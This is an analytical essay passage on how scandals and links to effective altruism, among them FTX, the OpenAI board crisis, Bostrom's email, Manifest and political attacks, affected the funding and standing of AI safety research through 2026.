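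No one knows whether employers penalise applicants with EA on their CVs. Anecdotes can't settle it, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Economists have measured racial discrimination by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the same method would work here. One version could mention running a university EA group and the other a debating society. If 20 percent of the ordinary applications got a reply and the true rate for the EA version were 15 percent, researchers would need about 900 applications of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. AI safety has too few jobs for a study of that size, but software and public policy have enough. Some AI safety employers might favour the EA version, so a study should report their replies separately.

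### Speaking about extinction at AI companies

Staff at AI companies have had more concrete reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies to end such agreements. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

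Two years later, far more employees were willing to give their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list of signatories to a public statement by AI company employees as of July 28. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (24 percent) were anonymous, compared with 46 percent for the 2024 letter. The named signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Signing is much safer when senior managers have signed too, so the lower share of anonymous signatures does not show that employees would feel free to contradict their managers.

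In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published video interviews with twelve people who worked or had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". SMARTmania notes that Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, that safety teams were over-represented, and that 10 of the 22 interviews it recorded were still unpublished. The series shows that some employees will speak on camera, but not how many colleagues agree with them or would be afraid to say so.

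The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that interviews like Palisade's mostly feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from taking part. He thinks the main obstacle is cultural pressure, and sometimes also a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He also sees this as evidence against the theory that talk of extinction is marketing, since a company that profited from the message would not stop its staff from spreading it. This explanation is his own, not a finding from Palisade's interviews.

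The record at Anthropic is mixed. Only one of Palisade's twelve participants had worked there, and he had left. But Anthropic employees were the largest group on the *Pacing the Frontier* list, with 533 signatures. Some have also spoken publicly as individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Many large companies restrict interviews on any subject, so Anthropic's staff may find it easier to post their own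 views than to give an outside group an interview.

Employees may keep quiet about AI risk for several reasons, and a better reputation for AI safety would remove only one of them, the fear that colleagues will call them doomers. They may also worry about breaking a contract or providing evidence for a lawsuit against their employer. Some may find it awkward to tell a colleague at lunch that AI might kill everyone, because that implies the colleague's project is dangerous.

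Those who do speak face suspicion because of their employer. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be wary of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Outsiders therefore have a reason to discount what she says about evidence that she can see through her job and they cannot.

### How donors weigh reputation

After FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists about their movement. Their satisfaction with it had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and more than 30 percent said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. Most still trusted EA organisations. These figures probably understate the damage, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to take the survey. They also measure how members felt, and donors and outsiders may have reacted differently.

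Open Philanthropy once had a principle of not worrying too much about appearances. In his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, argued that a funder looking for rare, very large successes should accept that most of its grants might fail. He said Open Philanthropy would accept sometimes looking overconfident or poorly informed, since always avoiding this would rule out some of the best opportunities.

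In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which together received less than 5 percent of its annual grants. Moskovitz wrote online that he wanted to fund fewer areas partly because each one gave critics more to attack. For the same reason, he declined to explain every choice. Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation behind LessWrong, reported that work in the rationalist community, including his own, had lost Good Ventures' support.

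This is close to a pure effect of association, because a group can lose a grant over how it reflects on the donor's other grants, whatever the quality of its work. But Moskovitz may also have thought less of some of these projects than Habryka did. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) roughly doubled its spending on AI safety the next year, so concern about reputation seems to have changed which groups received money more than how much the field received.

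### Critics who depend on the same donors

The same concentration of money can silence people who dislike EA. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*. The paper criticised the field's methods and its reliance on a narrow set of values. Cremer wrote afterwards that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising central figures in EA could cost them funding from funders such as Open Philanthropy. She and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, but they argued that a field whose researchers worked under that fear was not free.

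People in biosecurity, where Open Philanthropy was also a major donor, have made similar complaints. In 2023 a biosecurity researcher in Washington anonymously described EA-linked funders to Politico as "an epic infiltration". VentureBeat repeated the remark but gave no reason for the anonymity. The researcher may have feared losing a grant, or may have had an employer that banned talking to the press.

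Other critics have used their own names. In *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* (2019), Filippa Lentzos warned that heavy spending on one part of biosecurity might permanently change what the whole field studied and recommended. She was already an established researcher at King's College London, so her openness is weak evidence of how safe a doctoral student would feel. Dan Hendrycks, another open critic of grantmakers' influence, runs his own organisation.

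A broader version of the charge covers all of computer science. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a journal issue on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. The thousands of AI ethics papers at major conferences count against the strongest version of this claim, though a conference could accept papers on biased software and still reject ones that attack its sponsors.

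A donor can discourage criticism without punishing anyone. Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the field's money that a researcher who suspects it of holding grudges has few other places to apply. It could weaken that suspicion by funding some of its public critics, or by paying for their work through a panel it does not control.

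## Scandals and fringe figures, 2010 to 2026

For most of 2022, AI safety researchers who did not want to depend on Open Philanthropy could turn to another large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. The collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, remains the costliest scandal linked to the field. The others range from a philosopher's racist email to killings linked to a group that had broken with the rationalists.

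Judging how much a scandal harmed the standing of AI safety research requires knowing what the link was, who publicised it, what changed afterwards, and what else could have caused the change. Other causes are especially hard to separate out for FTX and later scandals. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. Interest in AI safety rose sharply over the following months, which could easily have hidden any damage from the FTX scandal.

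### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist before he was rich. William MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and encouraged him to earn money to give it away. The Standard adds that MacAskill reportedly put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to Fortune (2022).

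*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. AI received 76 of them, more than any other area, but only $20 million. Biosecurity and effective altruism itself each received at least $30 million.

The fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to make grants, and its staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. These outsiders made 60 of the 76 AI grants. More than 20 of their grants, worth $3,000 to $20,000 each, paid for university students' summer research and study, mostly on AI safety. Larger sums went to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant ($5 million), and to alignment theory at Cornell's mathematics department ($1.5 million). AI Impacts was due to receive up to $250,000 to repeat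 an earlier survey. Critics later questioned an AI Impacts survey because of its EA funding.

On November 2 the news site CoinDesk reported that Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda Research, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been using the money. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, warning in their letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported this the next morning, so readers learned of the link to philanthropy almost as soon as the collapse itself.

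It also affected universities. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that at least 20 researchers at top universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each, and that university projects had received over $13 million in total, though much of this was for subjects other than AI.

### Money that went back

American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover gifts the company made in the two years before it filed, if it was already insolvent or meant to cheat its creditors. They can do this even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A supplier can usually keep its payment by showing that it delivered goods of equal value, but a charity has generally given the donor nothing in return.

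Effective Ventures, then the parent of 80,000 Hours and several other EA organisations, paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, which was everything its British and American arms had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024) reports that the British arm's share was $4.3 million and that the charity was under investigation.

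The estate also pursued AI safety groups directly. In October 2023 it asked a court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety over at least $6.5 million the centre had received from FTX in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* adds that the centre had rejected an earlier request. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that the estate was seeking nearly $5 million from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong.

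Organisations that had taken FTX's money lost the most, as one would expect from Goffman's account of courtesy stigma. But bankruptcy law would produce the same pattern even if nobody thought less of the grantees.

### How much of the loss came from association

The Future Fund would have closed even if Bankman-Fried had lost his fortune honestly, so only losses beyond its closure count as harm from the association with him.

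Losing Bankman-Fried as a donor was serious in itself. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that expected funding for longtermist causes fell by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Two grantmakers that support smaller projects, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund, reported shortfalls of about $450,000 and $550,000 a month over the following half year, just as people who had lost Future Fund money needed somewhere else to apply. However, some of the expected money had never belonged to Bankman-Fried, because he had been spending customers' deposits.

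Open Philanthropy kept funding the field. In November 2022 it paused most new longtermist grants while it decided how much more selective to be, but it also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding. It had an ordinary financial reason for caution, since shares in Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year. Its spending on AI safety later grew well beyond the Future Fund's.

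The damage to effective altruism is easier to see. Rethink Priorities found that members' satisfaction and trust fell. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article in Khaleej Times, describes the movement as growing steadily until 2022 and then "badly damaged" by FTX. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement was growing again and pointed to attendance at a New York conference in October 2026. He has an interest in saying so, and conference attendance can rise while outsiders' opinions stay low.

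AI safety seems to have recovered faster than the movement that had supplied much of its money. Applications to the MATS training programme surged, and might have risen even more without the scandal, but ChatGPT and later models attracted far more students than any the scandal deterred.

### What people had known about Bankman-Fried

Some of the loss of trust was reasonable. TIME reported in March 2023 that several EA leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried years before FTX collapsed. Many of Alameda's early staff had left together in 2018, and some described the split in comments under the resignation letter. One said that Alameda had lost most of its early profits through bad trades and mismanagement, and remembered telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, but thought they had probably taken it as hyperbole. Other former employees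 disputed parts of the story, including whether departing staff had signed agreements not to criticise the firm.

A commenter from Lightcone claimed to have warned many colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. Lightcone still accepted a Future Fund grant. The commenter reasoned that taking money from someone untrustworthy left better donors with more to spend elsewhere. This makes sense if a grant involves only money, but a grantee also lends the donor some respectability, and an outsider who sees a list of grantees cannot know that one of them privately distrusts him.

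Nobody in that discussion claimed to have expected fraud on such a scale. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the crime. The charity did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders can do little to verify the finding.

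People may reasonably conclude from this that effective altruists judged a donor poorly, or were too slow to speak up about one, but that is weak evidence about the quality of their research.

### The Anthropic stake and the prison sentence

Bankman-Fried also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reports that the company was then valued at $3.4 billion. The investment let critics link a leading AI company to a convicted fraudster through effective altruism.

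FTX's stake in Anthropic does not seem to have deterred other investors. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Amazon said in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion the next month, while Bankman-Fried was on trial. When the FTX estate sold about two-thirds of its stake, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund bought $500 million worth, Data Center Dynamics reports. Another large buyer was Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked. However, investors who expect large profits have a strong reason to overlook an embarrassing shareholder.

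The sales raised about $1.34 billion in total. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and at that day's closing price the same stake would have been worth about $43.3 billion, according to the Ukrainian finance site Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). That is nearly 80 times what the main funders gave AI safety in 2025. Minfin warns that the figure does not account for later dilution, taxes or the effect on the price of selling so many shares. It is also not money the field lost, because Bankman-Fried had bought the stake while misusing customers' deposits. The estate's repayment plan gives most customers at least 118 percent of their accounts' dollar value when FTX failed, though those who held cryptocurrency missed the later rise in its price.

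A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy in November 2023. The following March, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The court found that customers lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence on June 12, 2026, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*. Politicians were still using his name to attack effective altruism four years after the collapse.

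### Neoreaction and Roko's basilisk

LessWrong was known for odd ideas and odd company long before FTX. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. If so, reading the post put a person at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. The ban made the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk", and in 2014 Slate introduced it to a general audience as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Yudkowsky said he had never believed the argument worked and had only wanted to stop people spreading a potentially harmful idea.

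The other early embarrassment was neoreaction, a movement of bloggers who wanted to replace democracy with something closer to monarchy or corporate rule. Its best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, had commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published before he founded LessWrong. Michael Anissimov, a former media director at MIRI, later ran a neoreactionary site. After TechCrunch described the movement in 2013, Yudkowsky publicly denied any connection to it. Scott Alexander, the community's most popular blogger, had already published a long rebuttal that year. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 28 of 3,060 respondents, under 1 percent, called themselves neoreactionaries.

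Neither story seems to have cost AI safety researchers money. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, and its published reservations about MIRI were about the quality and relevance of the research. Some academics may have quietly dismissed the field because of these stories, but most had never taken it seriously anyway.

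### Two stories in January 2023

Two months after FTX collapsed, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that the Future of Life Institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected to Nya Dagbladet, an online newspaper that Expo describes as far-right, a label the newspaper rejects. The brother of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had written for the newspaper. The institute confirmed that it had signed a letter of intent but said it had withdrawn the offer in November after further checks and never paid any money.

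That March the same institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Swedish story had plainly not stopped people from associating with the institute. The institute was also unusually well protected if donors got nervous, because it had received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021.

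In January 2023, Nick Bostrom published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He released it with an apology after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. Vice and other outlets covered it. Many effective altruists objected to the apology as well as the email, because the apology repudiated the email but left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Bostrom later quoted the University of Oxford's investigation as concluding that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

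The scandal over Nick Bostrom's email was probably not the main cause of Oxford's decision to close his Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the email became public, and the institute blamed the closure on a long struggle with the faculty's administration. The scandal may still have left the institute with fewer defenders at the end.

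### Yudkowsky's TIME article

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant that states should use force to uphold an international agreement, but many critics read it as a call to bomb computers. When a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone would die, people in the briefing room laughed.

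The article also brought people into the AI safety movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore, came across it and went on to run organisations that warn the public about extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want AI shut down.

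Policymakers kept paying attention to AI risk in the months after Yudkowsky's article. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and that November Britain hosted a summit on the subject. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the release of GPT-4 all happened within weeks of the article, so Yudkowsky should not get much of the credit or blame.

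### The OpenAI board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British arm. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

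AI safety advocates therefore lost influence over a leading AI company, but it is less clear whether the EA association caused the loss. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Directors with no link to effective altruism would probably have faced the same revolt.

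The affair still gave people in Silicon Valley a simple story about effective altruists wrecking a successful company. A startup founder who believes that story has a practical reason to keep EA-linked candidates off a board.

### Manifest

Manifest is a conference about forecasting and prediction markets, run by people from the betting site Manifold. In June 2024 The Guardian reported that several Manifest guests had promoted eugenics or racist ideas. They included Richard Hanania, who had written for white supremacist sites under a pseudonym in his youth and has since disavowed those articles. The organisers defended inviting people whose views they did not share.

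The conference was not about AI safety, but it was linked to the field through its venue, a Berkeley campus owned by Lightcone, and through people who attended AI safety events too. The Guardian also tied the conference to FTX, whose estate was then suing Lightcone. The Future Fund had put $1 million into Manifold as well. A single article thus covered Bankman-Fried, LessWrong and scientific racism together.

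In the same month, Good Ventures announced the cuts that ended its support for Lightcone. Given Moskovitz's worries about reputation, the rationalists' associations probably contributed to the decision. A single conference is unlikely to have done so, because large funders rarely make such decisions in a few days.

### Violence

The Zizians are a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who had moved in Bay Area rationalist circles and written about AI alignment. They came to regard MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, as corrupt, and in 2019 police arrested several of them at a protest outside a rationalist event. The Associated Press and others have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead include a landlord in California, a couple in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and an associate of the group whom the landlord shot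 in what he said was self-defence. Prosecutors have charged several people over the violence, but their association with the group does not establish their guilt.

Newspapers around the world covered the killings, often with AI in the headline, but no funder or university is known to have left the field because of them. The rationalists could defend themselves unusually well because they had publicly warned others about the group years earlier.

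On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Moreno-Gama had written online about the danger of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, but the two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

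Thirty-four messages on a server that anyone can join are a weak link to PauseAI, and they do not show that the group encouraged him. A more troubling argument is that anyone who sincerely believes AI companies are about to kill everybody might conclude that violence is justified. Transformer responds by comparing the situation to climate activism, where decades of warnings about catastrophe have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect.

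The attack did not obviously make the public less worried about AI. Some social media users cheered it under their own names, while people in AI safety quickly condemned it. In YouGov's poll about a month later, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but without a matching poll from just before the attack, it is unclear whether the share had fallen.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a charge that goes beyond these scandals. Their 2024 paper groups seven sets of ideas under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings beyond their present limits. Extropians also hope for unlimited progress, singularitarians for a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and cosmists for expansion into space.

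The argument starts with the origins of transhumanism, a word popularised in the 1950s by the biologist Julian Huxley, who was also a leading eugenicist. Gebru and Torres hold that the later movements kept the aim of producing superior beings and the habit of ranking people by intelligence. As evidence they cite a 2002 paper on existential risks in which Bostrom discussed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children.

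They then connect this history to AI, arguing that those who race to build human-level AI and those who warn about it share a utopian picture in which AI either brings about paradise or destroys the chance of it. Pursuing that picture, they say, concentrates power in a few companies and harms people who are already badly off. They also argue that a system meant to do everything cannot be properly tested, because engineers need to know what a machine is for before they can judge whether it is safe. They recommend building systems for specific, well-defined tasks.

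An idea can have disreputable origins and still be true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed correlation and much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and nobody thinks this makes a correlation coefficient wrong. Gebru and Torres could answer that they object to values that survive today, as well as to where those values came from. That is a fair answer if the values do survive, but Gebru and Torres would have to show this for each group separately.

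Writers also disagree about whether the seven groups belong together. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the label resembles a conspiracy theory and ignores a long tradition of left-wing transhumanism. The effective altruist writer Ozy Brennan similarly complained that it blurs real disagreements among the people it covers. Many effective altruists give to malaria charities and have no interest in colonising space. Some of those who want to ban superintelligence read the same books as those who want to build it quickly, but the two camps are political opponents.

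The claim about AI risk is the weakest part of the argument. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and Wiener gave his warning in 1960. At that time, the only one of the movements that existed was an early form of transhumanism. Hinton and Bengio became concerned after decades of work in machine learning. People can also object to being killed by a machine without holding any theory about trillions of future people. The argument about testing is stronger. It doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and many AI safety researchers would accept a good part of it.

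If the charge has harmed the field at all, it has probably done so by reducing cooperation with AI ethics researchers. But Gebru and her colleagues had already attacked the pause letter's longtermism in March 2023, and the two fields were publishing separately before that, so the paper may have done more to explain an existing split than to widen it.

### Which cases cost the field something

| Case | Visible loss to AI safety work | Other likely causes |
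|---|---|---|
| FTX, 2022 | A major donor, repaid grants and trust within EA | Most of the money would also have gone in an honest bankruptcy |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Two board seats | Staff loyalty to Altman and a pending share sale |
| Rationalist associations, including Manifest, 2024 | Good Ventures' support for some groups | Doubts about the projects and a wish to fund fewer areas |
| Bostrom's email, 2023 | Bad press, and perhaps some support for his institute | The institute's hiring freeze began in 2020 |
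| TESCREAL paper, 2024 | Perhaps cooperation with AI ethics researchers | The two fields were already apart |
| Yudkowsky's article, 2023 | Ridicule, with some recruits gained | Many other AI stories broke that spring |
| Zizian killings and the attack on Altman's home | Bad press | Rising alarm about AI could hide a loss |
| The basilisk, neoreaction and Nya Dagbladet | None | Not applicable |

Scandals did the most damage when the person involved controlled something the field needed. Bankman-Fried had money and the OpenAI directors had votes, while bloggers with repellent opinions usually had neither. Good Ventures is the main exception, because a wealthy donor there withdrew funding from groups that might embarrass him. It is also the clearest case of groups losing grants because of association itself.

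The cases do not support the prediction, drawn from the chemical industry, that smaller scandals do more harm after a large one. The stories about Bostrom and Nya Dagbladet broke within ten weeks of FTX's collapse, when the prediction implies they would do the most harm. Yet by the end of May 2023, some of the best-known scientists in AI had signed a warning about extinction. The field might have fared worse that spring without ChatGPT.

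The field's dependence on a few committed donors also makes damage harder to see. People who have believed in AI risk for a decade are unlikely to stop giving because of a newspaper story about a conference. Such a story is more likely to put off a foundation or government agency considering its first grant, and that loss leaves little evidence.

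## Governments and the effective altruism label, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, officials in Washington began to treat links with effective altruism as suspicious, after journalists traced the movement's money to people who were advising the government on AI. By February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, was denouncing the movement by name while barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which had just refused a contract term he wanted. Most official attacks on effective altruists came during other disputes like this one, so it is hard to tell how much effect the label itself had.

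### Fellows, RAND and Biden's order

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's fellows worked for congressional committees and at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Outside groups have lent experts to Congress for decades, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which sends scientists every year. Critics objected that Horizon's money came mainly from one donor with its own views on AI policy, and that legislators might not know who was paying the advisers in their offices.

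Two months later Politico turned to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has advised the American military since the 1940s. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Joe Biden's White House and had long-standing ties to EA. Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion article from March 2024, puts RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy at $25 million. The Daily Beast's editors later corrected a passage about whether RAND had drafted the order. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News in 2025 that Matheny had "no role" in the order and that RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked. These accounts conflict less than they appear to,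 since people who supply expertise for an order usually influence its contents.

The Daily Beast article also shows how hard it is to shed the label. A State Department-funded report on AI risk came out that week, and Edouard Harris, who co-wrote it, insisted that he was not an effective altruist. The article still suggests that he shares many of the movement's views, because he had been on LessWrong for years and had once collaborated with MIRI, and it is hard to see what he could have said to outweigh those ties.

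In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee made a narrower complaint about how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was choosing outside groups to receive research money from its new AI Safety Institute. They wanted an open process, which is a fair request whoever the grantees are.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity and complained that political appointees were rushing the hire. The story relied on anonymous sources, and the number of staff who objected is not publicly known.

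Christiano had strong technical qualifications. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train chatbots to follow instructions. The Daily Beast article instead attacks him for his forecasts, saying he predicted a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. He had given roughly those odds of "doom" on a podcast in spring 2023, but his written estimates from that time were more careful. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. A scientist who considers such numbers baseless could reasonably oppose giving him a senior post at an institute devoted to measurement, whether or not he had ties to effective altruism.

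Despite the opposition, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named Christiano head of AI safety at the institute in April 2024, and no mass resignation became public. He kept the post under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute but did not abolish it.

### "Woke AI" and the renamed institutes

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. They announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day, so they were evidently not trying to avoid companies with EA ties.

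Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, followed in June, turning the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complaining about "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. But he also told the centre to evaluate models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, which is much of what AI safety researchers had wanted it to do.

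The administration's campaign against "woke AI", its name for models it accused of favouring left-wing views, helps explain Lutnick's mention of censorship. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In July Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

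Biased software is mainly a subject for AI ethics researchers, who are largely separate from the researchers concerned with human extinction. But Biden's order dealt with both subjects together, warning of discrimination and disinformation as well as threats to national security. A conservative who disliked the parts about discrimination had reason to distrust anything else that Biden's officials called safety. That distrust would probably have spread from one group's work to the other's even without effective altruists.

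Trump's AI Action Plan, published the same month as his order on "woke AI", partly separated AI safety from that dispute again. Safety research could keep official support if its backers described it as security. The plan directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but it also called for more research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, and for government tests of the most advanced models.

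### Jason Matheny

Fox News covered EA ties for a conservative audience in a September 2025 article about Matheny. An anonymous former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had been "very deliberate" about placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and among its contractors.

The article's strongest evidence is Matheny's own remarks to an effective altruism forum in 2017, when he worked for the intelligence agencies' research arm. He said there was "low-hanging fruit" in government jobs and that people in fairly junior positions could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended working for think tanks and for contractors who advise agencies on subjects such as biology.

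Many movements try to place their supporters in government. The Heritage Foundation, for example, built a database of conservatives ready to serve in Trump's second administration. Recruitment becomes a scandal if the recruits conceal who pays them or take instructions from a donor. The former official called it infiltration but gave no example of recruits doing either.

RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny believed in a wide range of views, that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI, and that much of its work addressed Trump's AI Action Plan. The reply may be accurate, but it is also what one would expect from an institution that depends on federal contracts and has learned that discussing existential threat is a liability. Outsiders can't tell whether RAND changed its research or only how it describes that research.

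### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a good relationship with the American military until late 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

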